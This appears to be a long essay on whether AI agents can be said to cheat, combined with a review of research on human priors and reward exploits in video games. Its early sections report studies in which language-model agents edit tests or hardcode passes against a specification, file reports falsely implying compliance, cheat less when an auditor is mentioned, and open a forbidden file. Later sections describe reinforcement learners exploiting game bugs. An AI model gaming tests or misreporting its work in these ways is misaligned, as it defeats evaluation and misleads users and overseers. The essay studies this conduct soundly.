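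Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked at what models write before and while they cheat. They wrote twenty small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. No honest solution could pass all five. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or made its program pass the faulty one.

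Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did so in 240 attempts, while five other models did in 467 out of 600. Two language models then judged the reasoning in those 467 cases. They agreed that the agent recognised the conflict between test and specification in 454 of them, but that it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 161. Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts. Two of the five models supplied only summaries of their reasoning, so the figures for those two may be too low.

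In a later experiment, Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, and that they should report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. This suggests that many of the agents that cheated earlier were choosing between two instructions rather than breaking one they knew was binding. It also shows that these agents respond to a rule when someone states it clearly, which a system that learns from scratch can't do.

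### Five conditions for a language-model agent

The first of the five conditions for human cheating, that a rule is in force, is clearly met in some cases and doubtful in others. The rules of chess forbid moving pieces by editing the board, and the instruction "Don't cheat!" leaves little doubt that a rule is in force. It is less clear that any rule forbids reading an answer file that the instructions never mentioned. A formalist would probably find no such rule, while D'Agostino would ask what people normally expect in such a test. Ozer and Nti's tasks are doubtful for another reason, because the agents had conflicting rules.

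The evidence does not settle whether the rule binds the agent. Suits and MacRae both require some kind of acceptance, but nobody asked these agents whether they wanted to take part. What models say about themselves might be evidence of acceptance. In written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut all 200 times, and then cheated in 103 of its 120 attempts at Ozer and Nti's programming tasks. Each dilemma was a separate conversation, and the model remembered none of them when it started the tasks, so it is hard to see how it could have been keeping or breaking a promise, though we would say that a person who did the same had broken their word.

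METR's human testers could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. METR notes that the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Still, if people and models both know what the task is for and the people mostly stick to it, something besides that knowledge probably keeps the people from cheating. They may feel bound by an agreement, or just fear losing the work.

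Knowledge of the rule is the condition with the most evidence behind it, though most of that evidence concerns particular acts. In nearly all of Ozer and Nti's cheating cases, the system recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and o3 disowned one exploit every time METR asked about it. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3 percent of the others. An agent that writes about an honesty test has at least connected its situation with honesty. But recognising a conflict falls short of recognising a breach, which happened in only about a third of Ozer and Nti's cases.

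The evidence also mostly supports the condition that the rule is broken for advantage. Reading the hidden answer reliably helped Roth and colleagues' agents to win, and they took shortcuts more often when winning was hard. Some of the planted bugs helped little, but a cheat can seek an advantage and fail to get it. Fraleigh's definition doesn't mention enjoyment, so a language model can meet this condition without enjoying winning. An agent that keeps adjusting its actions until it wins is pursuing the win in about as plain a sense as a program can.

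Concealment varies most from model to model. Kimi K3 made its program pass the faulty test in 83 of its 120 attempts at Ozer and Nti's tasks, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of those 83. Gemini 3.6 Flash did it in all 120 attempts, never clearly explained the conflict, and stated or implied in 64 of its reports that the program followed the specification. By Fraleigh's definition, Gemini's behaviour looks much more like cheating than Kimi's.

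But Fraleigh's cheat hides to escape a penalty, and an incomplete report might have other causes. The reasoning in 163 of the 467 cases did cover whether a grader or auditor would notice. When the instructions mentioned that a human auditor would review every change, Kimi K3 cheated in 26 of 60 attempts, down from 57 without the warning, and GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated less. The other three models' cheating rates barely changed. One of these models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reported least and cheated every time with or without the warning, so its underreporting may have had little to do with avoiding detection.

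### Does the reasoning cause the act?

Much of the evidence about what a system knows comes from its reasoning text, which may not describe what produced the act. One of Phan and colleagues' examples makes this evidence harder to rely on. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability, and the checking program had rejected seven designs. According to a summary of its reasoning, it concluded that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs because using them would misrepresent what it could do, but its next action was to open the colleague's file.

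This could be the purest case of knowing violation in these studies, since people also tell themselves that they mustn't do something and then do it. But the sentence may equally have had no connection with the action, in which case it is poor evidence about other actions too. Summerfield and colleagues call reasoning text "suggestive" and warn against over-interpreting it. They mention experiments in which researchers gave models a hint that changed their answers, and the reasoning often left the hint out.

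A defender of the third view can reply that leaving out a real influence is different from inventing a false one. If a model writes out a plan for an exploit and then carries it out, it would be a strange coincidence if the plan had no influence on what the model did. This reply works well for the plan but less well for a remark such as "this is cheating", because the model could carry out the same plan without making the remark.

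A better reply relies on experiments instead of the reasoning text. Researchers can change what an agent knows about the rule and see whether its behaviour changes, as Phan and colleagues did with their reminders and Ozer and Nti did with their clarification. Those changes had large effects, so an agent's grasp of a rule can influence what it does. But the clearest effects come from agents that obeyed the rule once they had it. Evidence of a knowing breach has to come from agents that were told the rule and broke it anyway, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash after "Don't cheat!", or o3, which still exploited one of METR's tasks in most runs after being instructed not to.

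Even then, the agent might not have counted its own act as cheating. A more direct test would be to delete the remark about cheating from the reasoning, let the agent continue from there, and see whether it acts differently.

### Talking about a norm and being bound by one

Another objection is that the words, though connected with the act, do not mean much. People often call it cheating when they exploit a loophole, and a language model learns from a great deal of what people have written, so it might produce the word in the right place without holding itself to any standard. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of what the actor believes or wants.

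*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a system could report reliably on its own workings without taking part in the practice in which people hold each other to what they say. Its reports would not be commitments that others could challenge and it would have to justify. On this account, no behaviour could show that the system is bound by norms, because being bound by norms depends on one's position among other people, not on an ability that a test could detect.

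*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how developers train these models. It argues that training meant to make them behave well selects for compliance that depends on circumstances, and cannot instil norms. If so, a language model may treat a ban on engine help much as the pinball agent treated the tilt, as a fact about which actions lead to bad outcomes.

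The point about copying human talk is weaker than it looks, because children also learn the word "cheating" from other people, and what matters is whether they can apply it. The models show some ability to do so. o3 disowned some of its exploits and defended others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the guess that broke a stated rule but kept looking for the stored answer. The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an actor playing a bank robber only pretends to steal, while the agents actually opened the files.

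Compliance that depends on circumstances doesn't show that a norm is absent either. Many drivers slow down only for speed cameras, but the speed limit still applies to them. In Fraleigh's definition, a human cheat tries to avoid detection, so following the rules only when watched would hardly disqualify a language model from being a cheat.

The argument in *Asymmetric Communication* is harder to answer, because it concerns whether an agent is bound by a rule, not what the agent knows. If it is right, a system that people don't hold to account can't cheat, however well it understands the rules. Someone who accepts this can still say that an agent knowingly broke a rule, which preserves most of the third view's distinction between o3 and the boat. But they couldn't call it cheating until people settle what, if anything, such agents owe to those who use them.

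### What went wrong with the talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have a broader complaint about research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, and much of what they say also applies to cheating. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers were convinced that apes could learn language. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted his own chimpanzee Nim's signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them.

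They see the same faults in the study of scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and language that assumes beliefs and intentions. They don't claim that scheming is impossible. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. Nobody can tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so one has to find out whether it keeps happening.

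Later studies have dealt with part of this problem. Roth and colleagues count hacks automatically, and Phan and colleagues compare different wordings of the same task. Ozer and Nti registered their main predictions for the programming tasks before collecting the data. They reported that two of these predictions, about the effects of pressure and of an auditor, failed once they corrected for the number of tests, which a collection of anecdotes could not have shown.

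The worry about prompting is harder to dismiss. In these experiments, the researchers make a shortcut available, often make honest success impossible, and then record that the agent takes the shortcut. This is a fair way to find out what an agent will do under pressure, but the one-sentence change in the chess test shows how much of the behaviour can come from the experimenter. Repetition is also weaker evidence of cheating than the tennis example suggests, because a player with poor eyesight would make bad calls repeatedly too. Bad calls that nearly always favoured the player would be stronger evidence.

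Summerfield and colleagues say that a deceiver has to give out false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and that evidence of this would justify stronger language. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 64 misleading reports come close, because in each case the judges found that the model had recognised in its reasoning the conflict that its report glossed over. But the evidence that the model had an accurate picture is a summary of its reasoning, so how close the reports come depends on how reliable that summary is.

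## What human players know before they start

Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without reading the manual has seen no more of its rules than the boat in CoastRunners had, yet most people work out what they should be doing within a few minutes. The usual explanation is that people have priors and learning systems don't. A prior is anything a player knows or assumes before its first move in a new game, which covers at least three kinds of knowledge:

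- Objects and physics. Things fall, a solid surface will hold you up, and two things that look alike probably behave alike.
- What games are usually for. Games have goals, exits are worth reaching, and people in a race try to finish it.
- What other players would accept. You may stare at a chessboard for ten minutes, but you may not move a piece while your opponent is out of the room.

Knowledge of what other players would accept is the most relevant to cheating. A player can know how spikes and ladders work without knowing that it is unfair to look at an opponent's cards.

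### A platform game with the pictures changed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on their knowledge of objects by making that knowledge unusable. They built a small browser game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps between platforms, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature, to fetch a key and take it to a door. Touching a hazard or falling off the bottom restarts the game. The player is rewarded only for reaching the door with the key.

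The researchers then changed how the game looked, and in a few versions how it handled, but kept its underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what finishing involved.

| Version | What changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
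| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | As "meaning hidden", with dummy blocks covering the rest of the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Footing hidden | Empty space looked much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
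| Similarity hidden | As "footing hidden", but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Awkward ladders | Climbing required alternate presses of left and right | 3.6 | 6 |
| Sideways gravity | The whole game was turned through 90 degrees | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Reversed controls | Each arrow key did the opposite of what it normally does | about 3 | more than in the original |
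| All object knowledge hidden | Meaning, objects, footing and similarity together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes therefore probably understates how hard it was. The researchers also made a version that added reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it themselves even after playing the earlier game hundreds of times.

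Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating. The second most important is that things that look the same act the same. Knowing what particular objects mean and knowing what can be stood on came next, and mattered about equally. Knowing how to use a ladder mattered least.

This ranking is less secure than it looks in the table, because the two slowest single-prior versions each hid something else too. Hiding meaning added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding objects as well added another 3.4. Hiding footing added 2.9 minutes, and hiding similarity as well added another 2.9. Measured this way, the four effects are fairly close. Dubey and colleagues also note that infants seem to acquire these priors in roughly the order of their importance, starting with a basic notion of objects at around two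 months. The idea is attractive, but a ranking from one game is only weak support for it.

To check whether the altered versions were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. A standard algorithm didn't come close to solving even the smaller game in 10 million steps, since it received no reward until the end, so they used an agent with an additional reward for curiosity. Hiding meaning, objects or footing made no significant difference to this agent, which suggests that the changes hurt people by removing knowledge they could use, and not merely by making the screen harder to read. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent played a smaller game and the agent's averages cover only training runs that succeeded.

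Hiding similarity did affect the agent, nearly doubling the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which detects the same visual patterns everywhere on the screen. So even an agent that learns from scratch can have a prior, if its designers have built one into the network.

### Fifteen minutes and 920 hours

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared beginners with a network on four commercial games. The beginners were told which keys to use, were offered a bonus for high scores, and played for at least 15 minutes. The network was an improved version of the one Mnih and colleagues had trained on Atari games. Within a few minutes, people passed the scores the network had reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, they also beat its score after 920 hours. In the other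 two, Amidar and Stargunner, the network eventually did better than people.

Tsividis and colleagues admit that comparing hours is unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system while the network has to learn to see. They therefore also compared how fast each improved from the same score, and people still improved much faster. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the gap as "orders of magnitude" even at matched levels of performance.

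The researchers then changed what people knew before playing Frostbite, a game in which a character builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Some players saw a blurred screen that made birds and fish unrecognisable. Others first read the game's original manual or watched a fairly good player for a minute and a half. In their first game, players with no special preparation averaged 356 points and those with the blurred screen averaged 417, which isn't a significant difference. Those who had watched someone play averaged 1,144, and those who had read the manual averaged 1,848.

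The blurring result may not contradict Dubey and colleagues, who found that people took more than twice as long to play when they couldn't tell what the objects were. The blur left the water, floes and igloo recognisable, and knowing about real birds doesn't help much in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. The scores also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Both groups of researchers think general assumptions about objects matter more than facts about particular ones.

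Four years later, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried giving such assumptions to a machine. They collected data from 300 people on 90 simple games and measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions. After that many actions, such an agent is still moving at random.

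Tsividis and colleagues built their agent, EMPA, with the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various types, that contact between objects has effects such as pushing or destroying, and that certain conditions win or lose the game. EMPA learns the details by deliberately making objects touch, then plans using the rules it has inferred. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of that of humans on 79 games. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, it failed badly on many of them.

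EMPA, however, had the advantage of receiving a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a commentary on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that EMPA's designers hard-coded a great deal and tuned the whole algorithm to their own set of games. EMPA is good evidence that assumptions like these are enough for fast learning in simple games, but weaker evidence that people learn the same way. Its designers also told it in advance that games can be won and lost, so it is unclear how much of its success came from knowing about objects and how much from knowing what games are for.

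### A new goal in Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) also compares people with a network on Frostbite. After about 924 hours of play, the network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for two hours. Later networks nearly matched the tester but still needed far more practice. If people and networks differed only in how fast they learn, better algorithms might remove the difference.

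"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also argues that people can switch goals in a game they already know. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, die as quickly as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little, so as not to embarrass them. The network can't do any of this without further training.

To get the lowest score, the network cannot simply choose the action with the lowest estimate of future points, because each estimate assumes that it will go back to trying to score points on the next move. The estimates are almost useless for the goal of touching every floe once.

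A reviewer of the paper objected that people and the network are solving different tasks, because a person has played games for years and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that this is their point. Their answer is reasonable if the aim is to build machines that learn like people. But the difference also makes the figure of 924 hours a poor measure of how well the network learns, given what it started with.

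Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, makes a related argument about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without human examples and whose only goal is to accumulate reward. People carry concepts from one game to another, so someone who understands a fork (one move that makes two threats) in tic-tac-toe can more easily recognise one in chess. Epstein suggests that people may be playing "for more than the win", but she reports no experiments.

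### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments are about objects and physics, and some also involve the purpose of a game.

| Experiment or argument | Objects and physics | What games are for | What other players would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues' altered games | Tested | Tested indirectly | Not tested |
| Frostbite with a blurred screen | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
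| Frostbite after reading the manual | Tested together with purpose | Tested together with objects | Not tested |
| EMPA on 90 games | Built in | Built in | Not tested |
| New goals in Frostbite | Assumed | Argued from examples | One example, not tested |

In Dubey and colleagues' game, the order in which people visited the key and the door indirectly tests what they inferred from the pictures. In the original version, nearly everyone reached the key first. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. People had therefore used the pictures to work out what they had to do as well as what the objects were.

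A smaller experiment by Dubey and colleagues is a better test of what people think games are for. They put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Knowledge of physics can't explain why a princess would be a goal, so the players must have brought that assumption from other games and stories. Dubey and colleagues leave further study of such assumptions to later work, including the belief that moving up and to the right usually means progress.

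None of these experiments could show what people know about acceptable play. The participants played alone, and the experimenters gave them no rule that the software didn't already enforce. Anyone who found a gap in a wall could have gone through it without wronging an opponent. Lake and colleagues' example of winning narrowly to spare a friend's feelings depends on knowing about other people, but they give it only as an illustration.

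Players learn from one another what counts as fair, as speedrunners do when they agree on which glitches to allow, so researchers could not remove this knowledge by changing a game's graphics. A suitable experiment would put a usable bug in a competitive game, vary what people knew about their opponents' expectations, and record who used the bug and who thought using it was fair. Comparing experienced players with people new to games could show how much these choices and judgments depend on having played with others.

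### Games without instructions in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of new puzzle games that come without instructions, to test how efficiently people and AI systems learn them. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few actions available, and must discover the rules and the goal. The designers set out to rely only on basic knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful movement. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This removes many of the clues that Dubey and colleagues' players relied on to decide where to go first.

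The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them completed, so the figure doesn't mean that every person can solve every game. At the March 2026 release, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

That figure isn't a share of games solved. The score for each level is roughly

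(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 percent for the level. Later levels also count for more. In a set of five-level games, an agent that finished only the first level of each, in twice the human number of actions, would score about 1.7 percent. The models in March did worse than that.

Some of the models' difficulty came from the format, so their scores alone don't show that they lacked the priors people have. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official set, cleared every level without being given the rules. It took a median of 24 steps, against 23 for people. This shows that Gemini could work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, but not that it could have solved the official set, because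 the public games are easier and some of the spatial puzzles were lost in the conversion to text.

Memory was another problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A person who forgot their reasoning between moves would probably do badly too, however much they knew about objects.

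By September 2026 the scores were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. This harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving reasoning. In a run on that harness at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

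In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The size of this advance depends on the harness, since the earlier Astra had already scored within a tenth of a point of 100 percent with one harness.

The claim that machines lack priors is wrong about language models, though it fairly describes systems that learn from scratch, apart from whatever their designers build in. The official instructions for ARC-AGI-3 include the sentences "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." An untrained network could not use these instructions. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about games and winning, so the instructions give it a reason to look for a goal before it has received any reward. Astra also kept notes on objects, positions and rules in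 its own shorthand. EMPA kept track of similar things, using assumptions that people had programmed into it.

Some of a model's prior knowledge may be narrower than a person's. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models were trained on material from its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour codes in its reasoning when nobody had mentioned them. Training on similar puzzles would make a high score weaker evidence of general ability, but whatever the model learned from them before its first move would still be a prior.

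ARC-AGI-3 is also a set of solitary puzzles, so it does not test what a model knows about acceptable play. The chess experiment by Phan and colleagues comes closer, since some models consulted the engine much less when the instructions mentioned playing "with other players". None of the studies of human learning described here tested people's knowledge of acceptable play as directly.

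## How missing knowledge shapes the strategies a system finds

People who see a door in a new game usually walk towards it, and few test every stretch of wall first. This saves time, but it also means they never learn what the wall might have done. A system that learns from scratch starts without the knowledge that doors are more promising than walls, so it finds some strategies that people overlook but misses some that are obvious to them.

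### The odds of a lucky sequence

An agent that starts with random actions and repeats whatever brought reward spends more and more time in the situations its early rewarded actions led to. Its later random actions then start from those situations. If an intended move and an unintended one lead to the same reward, training strengthens them equally.

What the agent finds first therefore depends on how easily random play runs into it. Some Atari games use all 18 of the console's actions, which are nine joystick positions with or without the fire button. Suppose a trick requires one exact sequence of four actions. A random player gets it right with probability

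(1/18)⁴ = 1 in 104,976

per attempt. For an exact sequence of ten, the chance is (1/18)¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.6 trillion. If an agent made 10 million random moves and each one began a new attempt, it would perform the four-action trick about 95 times. The chance of its performing the ten-action trick even once would be about 1 in 360,000.

Now suppose the game pays a point after each correct action in the sequence of ten. The agent needs about 18 tries to find the first action. Once it has learned that one, it can repeat it and look for the second, which takes another 18 tries on average. The whole sequence takes about 180 tries instead of 3.6 trillion. Even a single payment after the fifth action would cut the total to about 3.8 million. (This assumes that the agent learns from one payment. Real systems need many, but that applies to every version of the trick.)

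Most tricks are easier than this because they don't require an exact sequence. If half of the actions work at each step, a random player completes ten steps about once in 1,024 attempts. The boat in CoastRunners could steer fairly loosely and still hit a target occasionally, and the pinball agent could score by nudging the table at almost any moment.

Random actions also become rarer as training goes on. When only one action in ten is random, the chance that the agent makes one particular move it doesn't favour is 1 in 180, and the chance of two such moves in a row is 1 in 32,400. An agent with a habit that earns reward will therefore seldom stray more than a step or two from it. Discounting adds to the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a 50-point bonus 300 steps away is worth only about 2.5 points now.

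A system that learns from scratch tends to find exploits that are close to random play or that give rewards along the way, and to miss anything that requires a long sequence of actions without reward. The intended strategy often requires such a sequence. For example, fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon takes many more actions than killing the nearest monster.

### A million points in Q\*bert

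In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, which varies a network's parameters instead of its individual actions. Each round began with one set of parameters. The program made 798 copies, added random noise to each, and had every copy play one game. It then combined the noise from the 50 best copies:

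new parameters = old parameters + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise in the highest-scoring copy, ε₂ the noise in the next, and so on. The number σ sets the size of the noise, and the weights w add up to 1. In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' formula, the best copy has a weight of only about 8 percent, however many points it scored, so one lucky game can't change the network much.

The arithmetic of random sequences doesn't apply directly here, because each copy always took the action its network rated highest. A small change in the parameters can alter a habit for a whole game. A copy that happens to favour hopping left may do so hundreds of times, which random choices at each step would almost never produce.

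The method found two odd strategies. In one, the agent waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn another, so it could keep repeating the cycle. A person who thinks of death as failure might not look for points in dying. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also made the strategy possible by letting each training game continue after the agent lost a life.

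The other strategy used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The cubes began to blink, the second level didn't start, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. A person who had just finished a level would probably have waited for the next one.

The bug was hard to find and repeat. In the main comparison, none of the three training runs averaged more than 8,000 points after the equivalent of an hour on 800 processors. After five hours, they averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The agent made the bug work in only eight of the thirty test games behind the highest average. It scored low in the other 22, which used the same network and differed only in their starting conditions.

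Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why the bug occurred. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, as saying it "certainly doesn't look right". But Davis wasn't familiar with the code of the version the agent played.

### Surfing on boxes

The deepest exploit found by a from-scratch learner in these cases took hundreds of millions of games. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received anything for using the objects. The teams began by running and chasing, and then developed a series of strategies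 and responses:

- After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
- After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
- After 10 million more, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
- By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to "surf" on boxes.
- The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

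To surf, a seeker took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then grabbed the box beneath it and moved, and the box carried it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. In the real world, nobody can travel by pulling on the box they are standing on, so a person would have little reason to try. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, and Quanta Magazine reports that they did not anticipate box surfing.

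Random play is unlikely to have produced the whole manoeuvre from scratch, even over 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps. But by then the seekers could already move boxes and climb ramps, because climbing into shelters had earned them reward. They probably had to add only the last part, which was to hold on to the box and keep moving. Each earlier strategy had left them with fewer unrewarded steps to discover by chance.

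According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders also found an exploit. They pushed ramps into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This too was close to something the hiders had reason to do, since taking ramps to the edge was already a good defence. OpenAI, where the hide-and-seek team worked, says it is "quite often the case" that agents exploit an environment or its physics in an unintended way.

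But lack of knowledge wasn't enough to produce these strategies. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less between games, fewer of the stages appeared. When they trained on smaller batches of experience, the hiders never learned to lock away the ramps in the time allowed. All of these agents started with equally little knowledge, so the difference must have come from the amount and variety of their experience.

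### The flowers in Pokémon Red

When an agent must act for a long time without reward, one remedy is to reward it for exploring. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, did this in Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything important. The program stored shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all the stored ones.

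Rewarding the agent for new screens got it out of the first room quickly. It then stopped in the starting town, in an area with animated water and flowers and people walking around. These kept combining into new screens, so standing there earned reward more reliably than setting out for the next town. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

Even a quiet scene can supply a lot of novelty. Suppose three villagers can each stand in any of 20 places. That allows up to 8,000 arrangements, but a person would see only three villagers in a square and lose interest after a minute.

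Dharna and colleagues say that the trap depended on random animation, raw pixel input, and a reward for novelty. If the agent had received only the information that flowers were present, they argue, this exploit couldn't have happened. They add that with a different description of the screen, the agent might still find some new source of novelty in whatever it did receive.

Baker and colleagues saw a related effect when they rewarded agents in the hide-and-seek arena for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for hiding or seeking. When the reward depended only on the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes a great deal. When it also depended on details such as rotation and speed, they moved them much less, because there were easier ways to reach an unfamiliar situation. The researchers could get more interesting behaviour only by using knowledge the agents lacked to decide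 in advance which details were interesting.

### Drawn to the nearest coin

The same learning method can also miss a strategy that would be obvious to a person. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on four small games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. They trained five agents on each game, each starting from different random parameters.

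In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between two paths and can't go back. One has coins close by, and the other has more coins further away. The agents learned to take the better path on the smallest level, but on the largest they took the one with the nearby coins. An untrained agent starts next to that path, so it is very likely to take it anyway.

In Flower, a plant is worth nothing as a seed and up to ten points when fully grown. The agents found a route past all the plants and learned to follow it faster and faster, until the plants no longer had time to grow and the agents' scores fell. An untrained agent had scored higher because it lacked the skill to pick the plants early.

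In the game WaferThinMints, the player earns a point for each mint eaten, up to the ninth. Eating the tenth kills the player and loses 20 points. The only warning is a bar showing how full the character is. The agents avoided mints more after the first few, but they still played very badly and seemed to rely on their position as well as the bar.

The fourth game, Invest, lets the player give points to three bankers and get more back later:

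| Banker | Points paid | Points returned | Wait | Gain per 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 steps | 12 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 steps | 24 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 steps | 10 |

The last column assumes that the player reinvests immediately. Using all three bankers would bring in 46 points every 180 steps, but all five agents learned to use only the green one, who brings in 12. Investing first causes a loss, and the agents had learned to avoid the other two bankers before they could connect that loss with the later gain.

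After investing, each agent also ran to a far corner and waited there for its money, although this delayed the next investment. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom. The run took about as long as the banker took to pay, so the agents had apparently learned, wrongly, that touching the corner produced the payment. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did, and developed elaborate movements as if these brought the food.

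The table compares A2C with the best of six planning programs on each game. Planning programs can test moves on a copy of the game before making them, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that higher scores were possible.

| Game | A2C | Best planning program |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, small level | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, medium level | 3.79 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, large level | 2.0 | 4.0 |
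| Invest | 69.6 | 190.12 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 8.75 |

Bontrager and colleagues didn't test any people. They remark that humans are usually good at seeing DeceptiCoins as a single choice between two paths. This is plausible, since anyone who knows what coins are for can count them. It is less clear that everyone would be patient in Flower. The researchers mention the experiment in which some four-year-olds ate a marshmallow instead of waiting to earn a second one.

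Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw much the same failure in Seaquest, a submarine game. Their agents usually dived to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out, without surfacing for more. This scored far more than random play, and any small change to it probably scored less. The same method produced the million-point bug in the same study.

### Starting from human play

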